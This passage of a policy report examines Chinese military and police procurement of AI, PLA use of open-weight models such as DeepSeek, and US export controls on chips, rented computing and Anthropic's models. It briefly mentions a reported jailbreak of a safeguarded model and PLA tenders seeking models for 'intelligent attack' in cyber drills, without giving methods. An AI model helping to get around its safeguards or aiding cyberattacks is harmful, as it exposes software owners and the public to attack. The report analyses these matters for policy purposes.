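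The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, sets priorities for the armed forces, including the use of AI to speed up decisions and make strikes more precise. Its Equipment Development Department oversees major weapons programmes, which have usually gone to state-owned groups without open competition. For smaller purchases, units, academies and laboratories write their own requests and post the unclassified ones online. One PLA procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices of all kinds a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

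After the bidding, the buyer publishes an award notice with the winner, the three most competitive bids and usually the price. Even a small contract can be worth winning because it may lead to invitation-only work, which can be more profitable than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported AI or autonomous technology, so their sample includes drones, data systems and simulators as well as language models. The notices list 3,789 organisations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract.

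The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts. The table's counts of state-owned companies and their contracts are calculated from the study's other figures.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
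| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Companies that report no state ownership won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of their known value. The contracts are small by American standards. The 2,090 notices that list a price, including those for one-time winners, total $535.5 million, less than the combined ceilings of three of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with AI developers.

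China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars, drones and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. Another 114 went to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of public universities that work closely with the military. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. One of Shanghai Jiao Tong's projects was a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons at sea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

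iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts for work such as speech translation and decision support, more than any other company that reports no state ownership. iFlytek, in which the national AI fund holds shares, sold this business in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is close to what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion. A former engineer at a state aircraft institute founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. The PLA's Rocket Force has flown Tengden's TB-001 combat drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden is one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete weapons system.

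It is harder to tell whether military-civil fusion brought such companies into defence work. Two-thirds of the suppliers that report no state ownership were founded after 2010, when Beijing was opening up defence purchasing. But China's technology industry was also growing quickly, so many of these companies would probably have existed without the policy and might still have sold to the PLA. McFaul and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

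### What the contract notices leave out

Public procurement records leave out classified contracts, which may include the most important ones. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed autonomous combat aircraft and underwater drones, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The public contracts average a few hundred thousand dollars, so they are unlikely to have paid for the full development of such weapons.

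The supplier labels are also imprecise. The researchers classed a company as state-owned only if it described itself that way, so a start-up partly owned by a city fund could count as having no state ownership.

It is also difficult to judge how fair the competition is, because the notices list only the three best bids. State-owned companies won 63 percent of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, and the other two groups won 61 percent. The true success rates must be lower and could differ much more between the groups.

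The number of AI contracts grew by about 20 percent between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, from 1,039 to 1,249. Their value rose by 12.5 percent. The comparison leaves out January to April because some notices from early 2023 were missing.

### What the PLA wants to buy

A follow-up study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. PLA units wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, find ships and submarines, detect hidden flaws in computer networks and create deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA is particularly interested in software that supports commanders' decisions, because it sees this as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

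Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the units were testing ideas. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and could not tell which projects produced something the PLA adopted. Outsiders cannot easily check their reading because the requests are no longer online and the researchers do not cite individual documents.

### How an army can use a model without paying its developer

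Suppose a PLA unit wants a model that answers questions about its equipment manuals. A contractor downloads an open-weight model, copies it to servers on the unit's closed network and connects it to the manuals. The contractor may also train the model further on the unit's documents. The unit pays for the servers and the contractor's work. The model's developer receives no fee, sees none of the data and may never learn of the project.

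The PLA benefits greatly from civilian spending on AI, because the developers of the models it uses have already paid for training, which is the expensive part. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for just 16 Nvidia H100 chips to do research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Licences do little to prevent military use. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it for free. The licence for the original version of its V3 model forbade military use, but a developer cannot inspect a closed military network, and a Chinese company is unlikely to sue the PLA. Meta also banned military use of its open-weight Llama models, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted one.

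### What is known about military use of Chinese models

The best public evidence comes from procurement notices that name a model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models, including their military use. The table combines that report's notices, as summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), with others that McFaul and Bresnick found.

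| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network, with the option to adapt them |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A range for practising cyberattacks and defence |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images |
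| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command system |

The March 2025 notice called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and the committees found the same two phrases in a notice dated 10 July. The two notices may concern the same project. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

DeepSeek appears in PLA tenders far more often than its rivals. Reuters found a dozen tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, counted dozens of documents from a six-month period that requested DeepSeek. Neither count is complete. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the foundation examined. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company whose computing systems mainly use Huawei chips.

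A senior designer at a state aircraft institute in Shenyang, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. His statement is better evidence of use than a tender, although research at a design institute is far removed from combat.

PLA experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology wrote that its design cuts the energy needed for training by about 40 percent compared with models like GPT-4. OpenAI has never published the figures needed to check this claim. Experts at an army artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They described V3 as more compact, but the full versions of both models have 671 billion parameters, so their comparison may not be reliable. Other analysts worried that data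 could leak and that officers might be unable to follow a model's reasoning.

Military researchers have also trained models of their own. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that the researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as training material (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Recorded Future (2025) describes a patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on several kinds of intelligence, including reports from human sources and intercepted signals, though the application doesn't show that the model was built.

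### Whether military demand has changed frontier models

There is good evidence that the PLA wants to use Chinese frontier models, but no public evidence that its demand has changed how developers train them. The order of events suggests that technology has mostly moved from civilian developers to the military. DeepSeek became famous with R1 in January 2025, and military notices naming it increased through the rest of that year.

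The known contracts are too small to give frontier developers a strong financial reason to change what they build. The $535.5 million in the Georgetown sample averages about $268 million a year. Even if all of it had gone to the six leading Chinese developers, it would equal about 2 percent of the $11 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates they were earning from models in September 2026. Most of it went to other suppliers, for products such as drones and ship-tracking software, and military demand may well have changed what those suppliers build. Secret contracts could raise the total, but it would have to be many times larger to rival civilian sales.

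Zhipu is the most suspicious case. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have asked for a military version of GLM, or for ordinary technical help with a model they already had. Any influence on Zhipu's models is therefore an inference from evidence of contact.

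Releasing models openly helps the PLA, but it also has a strong commercial explanation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how low prices and free downloads attract users, whose work helps improve the models and attracts more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026. The House committees see open release as a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. Both accounts can be partly right, and neither depends on the PLA having asked for open models.

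Military demand may have more influence on which chips developers use. The PLA wants systems that can run on Chinese hardware, which gives developers a reason to support Huawei's chips. But Beijing's civilian policies also encourage this, with much more money, so the military's separate effect is probably impossible to measure.

The public record is weakest on informal pressure on developers. Chinese law requires companies to assist with intelligence work, and a developer could not safely publicise a secret request. Better evidence of military involvement in a model's development would be a direct development contract, military data in the training set, or staff assigned to a military version.

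### Police contracts and facial recognition

The police are another important state customer for AI. China has spent more on internal security than on defence for several years, according to Probasco and colleagues. Police forces buy cameras, facial recognition and software that combines personal records. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition. Much of the demand therefore came from a desire for political control.

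These contracts can also give a company data. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang hired a company to provide a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can use such images to improve its algorithms, which it can then use to track shoppers for a retail chain.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this access led to more commercial products. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with official software registrations. They compared companies whose first police contract came from an area with many high-resolution cameras per person against those whose first came from an area with few. Both groups had police contracts, so the comparison largely excludes the general benefits of having the state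 as a customer.

Three years after the contract, the companies in areas with few cameras had released about 5.8 more commercial products than would otherwise be expected, and those in areas with many cameras about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of richer data, and equals 20.2 percent of the number of commercial products before the contract. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Richer data also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9 percent.

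Police in areas with many cameras tended to hire older companies with more capital, which might have grown faster anyway. But before the contracts, these companies' output had followed a similar trend to that of companies hired in areas with fewer cameras. The result also held when the economists adjusted for earlier productivity and contract size, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or looked only at companies working outside their home province. The data therefore probably did affect the companies' output.

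Beraja and colleagues could not see which data a company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. They sorted products by intended customer using a neural network that was right only about 72 percent of the time. Counting registrations also gives minor and major products equal weight, although the result was similar when they counted only major releases.

### Why the finding may not apply to language models

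Police video was valuable to facial-recognition companies because they had few other sources of so many faces. Language models learn mostly from text, code and other material that developers can collect online, license or generate with another model. In the economists' theory, government data may have no effect if private data is a close enough substitute, and the effect can be negative if government work takes engineers away from commercial products.

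Open-weight models also separate the company that develops a model from the one that can learn from government data. A facial-recognition company that works for the police can learn from their data and reuse what it has learned. When a contractor installs DeepSeek's model on a police network, the contractor may develop better products, but DeepSeek learns nothing from the data, so the work does not necessarily advance frontier AI.

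Police use of language models also seems to be at an early stage. The Jamestown Foundation describes trials in video surveillance and case analysis, but says officers mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because the foundation's source is a 2024 book published before DeepSeek became widely known.

State data could still help where private substitutes are scarce, as with medical records, satellite images or recordings of regional dialects. The developer would need permission to train on the data and to reuse the result in its commercial models.

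## Controls on chips, models and investment

An export control is a legal limit on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or nationals. The US government uses these controls to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese developers, and in June 2026 it applied them for the first time to an American developer's models. Controls need little public money because companies that lose sales bear most of the cost.

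A restriction can drive development as well as hinder it. Suppose a Chinese developer can buy an American chip, or a Chinese one that does half as much work for the same price. It will buy the American chip, and the Chinese maker will have few customers to pay for a better design or report faults in its software. If Washington bans exports of the American chip to China, computing costs the developer twice as much, so it trains fewer or smaller models. But the Chinese maker now has guaranteed customers, and the developer's engineers have a strong reason to waste less computing. The ban slows the developer at first, but its effect ten years later depends on how fast the Chinese chip improves compared with the American one.

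### Chip controls since 2022

A company that wants to export a controlled chip must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. The rules also cover many chips and machines made abroad with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The table combines the timelines in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) with official notices.

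| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | China needs licences for advanced chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Wider limits catch chips designed to fall just below the first ones, and cover Chinese companies' foreign branches |
| December 2024 | New limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | President Biden extends chip licensing to the whole world, but President Trump drops the rule in May before it takes effect |
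| April 2025 | Trump halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allows them again three months later |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 licence applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Foreign data centres need licences to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

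Nvidia redesigned its products after each of the first two rules. The 2022 rule limited both a chip's calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links. After the 2023 rule banned the H800, Nvidia created the H20, which calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory, so it still runs trained models well.

The December 2024 package extended controls further up the supply chain to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor in an AI chip. Without enough of it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. BIS also added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

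In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed another route around US chip controls, in which a Chinese company designed its own AI chip and had a foreign factory make it, hiding the chip's purpose or the real customer. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or they can show otherwise.

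### Nvidia's sales to China

The H200 does roughly six times as many calculations per second as the H20. To get a licence, an exporter must show that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must be able to test the chips, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The government's 25 percent share of each sale gives it a financial interest in approving exports that its security officials may oppose. If a chip sold for $30,000, the government would earn $7,500.

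The administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters, which cited licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026. If all of them matched the H200, they would provide about as much computing power as 900,000 H100s. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million chips this year. Each has about half to three quarters of an H100's performance, so together they equal between 750,000 and 1.1 million H100s. The approved sales would therefore provide roughly as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

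In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the chips newly approved for export, according to testimony by Lohn (2026). Beijing seems to prefer domestic suppliers, even if that leaves Chinese developers short of chips. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that his company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

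### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent time abroad on Nvidia's best chips, which they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted this remote access in a rule that took effect on 19 November. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, normally writes its own export rules, so the statement suggests that the departments disagreed.

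The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies computing capacity above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, whereas frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips. Connected sites count together, which stops a provider from splitting one large cluster into many small ones.

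Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the other main changes:

- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the supplier reports the shipment.
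- Factories have fewer ways to show that a Chinese-designed processor is not a restricted AI chip.
- Biden's worldwide licensing rule is formally gone, along with its separate control on model weights, the trained parameters of a model.

The older chip controls remain in force, and the technical definition of an advanced chip has not changed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

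The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS now argues that some of this renting already required a licence before the rule, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. If a court rejected the agency's authority over services, BIS could still control the sale of new chips to these data centres, but it would have less power over chips already there.

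### How Chinese developers cope with scarce chips

Chinese companies depend heavily on rented foreign machines, which BIS is trying to stop them from using. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these machines provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's production for the year. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated the rented share of all Chinese compute at over a third, so these estimates can vary a lot with the method.

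Before BIS issued the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's total compute would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. Rented foreign machines would supply 2.8 million of that. Even if China lost all of them, it would still have about 6 million, or 30 percent more than it has now. The rule can slow the growth of Chinese compute considerably but is unlikely to reduce the total.

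ChinaTalk calculates that the rule would add about six months to the American lead if Commerce enforced it. Lenders are already reconsidering a plan to finance chips that a Singapore company would rent to ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. But Chinese companies are also looking for machines in Europe and the United States, through local firms with no obvious link to China. The rule does not yet clearly cover data centres in the United States.

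Smuggling is the other main way to get the best chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Smugglers typically order complete servers through companies in third countries, which then send them on. Nvidia has software that can show where its chips are operating but opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory. On 30 November, after a scandal over diverted chips, it said it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to use the software, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026).

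Developers have also learned to do more with each chip. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved part of each chip for managing communication, so that the H800's slower links delayed the calculations less. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. This figure caused Nvidia's market value to fall by almost $600 billion in one day. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

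The controls gave DeepSeek a reason to work around slow links, but every developer benefits from cheaper training, and some of its methods might have appeared without the controls. DeepSeek also published its techniques, which American companies can use on far more chips, so efficiency alone does not close the gap. A chip shortage also limits research into efficiency, because engineers need spare machines to test their ideas. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese developers find it harder to attract researchers partly because they have less computing power for experiments.

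### How far Huawei is behind

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia will also make about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) combine the differences in chip power and chip numbers to estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

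Much of this gap comes from the controls on equipment. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It therefore cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can. Chinese replacements for those machines will probably not arrive before 2030. Heffernan also cites an estimate that only 26 percent of SMIC's most advanced chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck.

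Huawei compensates by connecting thousands of chips into one system, but its largest sites are still small by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to work out the buildings' power capacity from the type, size and number of cooling units. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

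Cottier and Bye concluded that the Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. Together these chips have about the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The plausible range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI has studied are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison is a good measure of the largest training run a Chinese developer could do at one site on Huawei chips, but not of the two countries' total compute.

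### DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

Huawei needs a leading model developer to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips because it cannot buy enough American ones. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), DeepSeek's engineers have written software that makes Huawei's Ascend chips more useful for DeepSeek's models. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

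On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system was already handling heavy traffic from real users and that Chinese chips had shown they could provide top-quality service. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a Chinese state media report, states that each chip brought in the equivalent of 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices.

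The same figures show that Huawei still lags behind. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens (pieces of text), the Ascend system typically took 277 milliseconds to begin an answer, compared with 205 on an unnamed competitor's chips, a difference users would hardly notice. But each Ascend chip earned only about 37 percent as much as the competitor's, according to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, which implies about 320 yuan an hour for the competitor's. DeepSeek did not give the chips' prices or electricity use, so it is unclear which system is more profitable. The Ascend system could be, if its chips cost less than 37 percent as much to buy and run.

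Running a model is also easier than training one, because a fault during training can stop thousands of chips at once. An analysis cited by ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia for training. It found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled the chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If it succeeds with mostly Huawei hardware, that will be much stronger evidence of self-reliance than the December statement.

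### The June 2026 restrictions on American models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models. Developers can offer their most capable models to officials for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was already testing models before release under agreements with the main developers.

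On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against dangerous requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was only for trusted partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in their software.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from both models (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

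Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the order. He wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. The public still could not use Fable 5.

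The same day, OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and was limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners. No order forced OpenAI to do this, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, and a request is harder to refuse when officials could issue an order instead.

The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added new safeguards and given government partners more early access to its models. The company was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, or ways to get around a model's safeguards.

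### Why the government acted

According to Reddie, officials acted after an Amazon researcher found a possible jailbreak in Fable 5 and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on. The concern was that attackers could use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other models already on the market could do the same things. It also said the government had not given it detailed written evidence, according to the National Law Review.

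The rest is disputed, and the order is not public. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that at least one security researcher who saw Amazon's work considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. Another report, based on a single source, said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

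The order blocked only foreigners, which makes more sense as a response to Chinese copying than to a jailbreak, since American criminals could exploit a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. But officials may have chosen this form because it was the fastest legal tool they had, in which case it is weak evidence of their reasons.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests for such cases. A government could restrict only models that give an adversary something new, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if similar models are widely available. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. The argument for the second is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may be too late. But almost every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so the second test would let officials block nearly any of them. The government already has a centre that can measure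 what models do, but it has not published a standard for which results would lead to a restriction.

### When online access counts as an export

When someone abroad uses Claude, they send a question and receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Export law covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border, and lawyers disagree about whether this exchange fits any of those categories.

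The Commerce Department's order seems to rely on the idea of a "deemed export", which Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, even though the plans stay in the United States. By the same reasoning, giving a foreign employee access to an AI model would be an export.

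The practical argument for this reading is that a model that can write a working cyberattack may be as useful to an adversary through a website as on the adversary's own computers. But someone using the model through a website cannot study or change its weights, and most answers, such as those about cooking, contain nothing sensitive and are hard to describe as controlled technology. A narrower rule could cover only the answers that contain controlled information, but the developer would then have to judge millions of conversations.

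The order lasted 18 days, which left little time for a court to settle the matter. In November BIS abolished the only export category written for model weights, so the regulations are now less clear about models. The agency's new rule on rented computing raises a similar question, because it also treats remote access to a capability as something the government can license. Hoefer warns that a series of individual orders can gradually become a policy without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation.

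Chinese officials are also considering tighter limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to reports cited in The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*. Such limits would be hard to combine with open-weight releases, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Limits on investment

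The US government also restricts American investment in Chinese AI. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 bans Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military or mass-surveillance purposes, or that train a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations. If training uses more than 10²³ calculations but does not exceed the ban's threshold, the investor must notify the Treasury. Congress wrote the restrictions into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to update its rules.

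At a realistic speed of 400 trillion calculations per second for each chip, 10,000 H100s would reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about 29 days. DeepSeek's V3 was below that threshold. A common formula estimates the calculations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens and by six. For V3, that is 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. More efficient training lets Chinese developers build more capable models before the ban applies to them.

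The rule is also unlikely to explain most of the decline in foreign venture capital in China, which began years before the rule took effect. American investors can supply expertise and contacts as well as money. But a developer such as DeepSeek, which turned private investors away in 2026, would gain little from American capital. Smaller companies may be affected more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that a lack of capital and chips holds back Chinese developers, especially start-ups.

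Both governments also screen foreign investment. In the United States, a committee of several departments can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase of an American company. China has had a similar review since January 2021. Foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a Chinese company in important information technology, and officials can prohibit the deal or attach conditions.

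### Whether controls preserve the American lead

The best argument for chip controls is that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had described limited access to chips as a major constraint. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. China's abundant electricity helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

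Opponents, including Huang, reply that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia's advantage depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI engineers learn. As long as Chinese developers used CUDA, they had little reason to improve Huawei's alternative, but DeepSeek's recent work suggests this has changed. Nvidia has also lost revenue it could have spent on research. RAND concluded in 2025 that the controls would probably strengthen parts of China's chip industry, although it considered them important for slowing Chinese AI.

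This objection holds only if China would have stayed dependent on American chips had the United States kept selling them. China founded its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad chip controls, and its regulators now discourage purchases of American chips even when Washington allows the sales. Huawei would therefore have had state support and some guaranteed customers even without the controls. The controls probably made private developers more willing to use Huawei's chips, because those who feared losing their American supplier had reason to prepare another.

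Restrictions on chips and on chipmaking equipment affect Huawei in opposite ways, though opponents of controls tend to treat them as one policy. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei more customers, but the limits on lithography machines and memory keep it from making enough chips to supply them. While the equipment limits hold, the extra demand mostly gives Huawei longer waiting lists and more money for research. If China learns to make the machines itself, the demand and software Huawei has accumulated will help it expand quickly.

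Over the next few years, the controls will probably slow China's frontier developers more than they help them. The compute that China rents abroad is worth more than Huawei's annual output, so losing it would hurt developers more than a sudden doubling of that output would help. The balance after 2030 is much harder to predict because it depends on how far Chinese lithography advances, whether Washington enforces its rules, and how much an American lead of a few months matters by then.

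## Evidence on whether state support speeds up frontier AI

The United States and China both spend public money on AI and have strong AI developers. This does not prove that the spending made the developers strong, because a rich country with a large technology industry can have both for other reasons. Some researchers have looked for the cause by comparing the two countries. Economists have instead compared what happened to companies, industries and towns that received different amounts of public research money.

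### The claim that state support is decisive

"Pathways to Technological Hegemony", by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, researchers at two Brazilian universities, makes the strongest claim for the state. It concludes that government investment and military integration are the "most decisive factors" in AI leadership. According to Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race*, the researchers do not consider a thriving private technology sector essential. They accept that companies such as Google and OpenAI matter, but think those companies would achieve much less without public money and military uses for their work.

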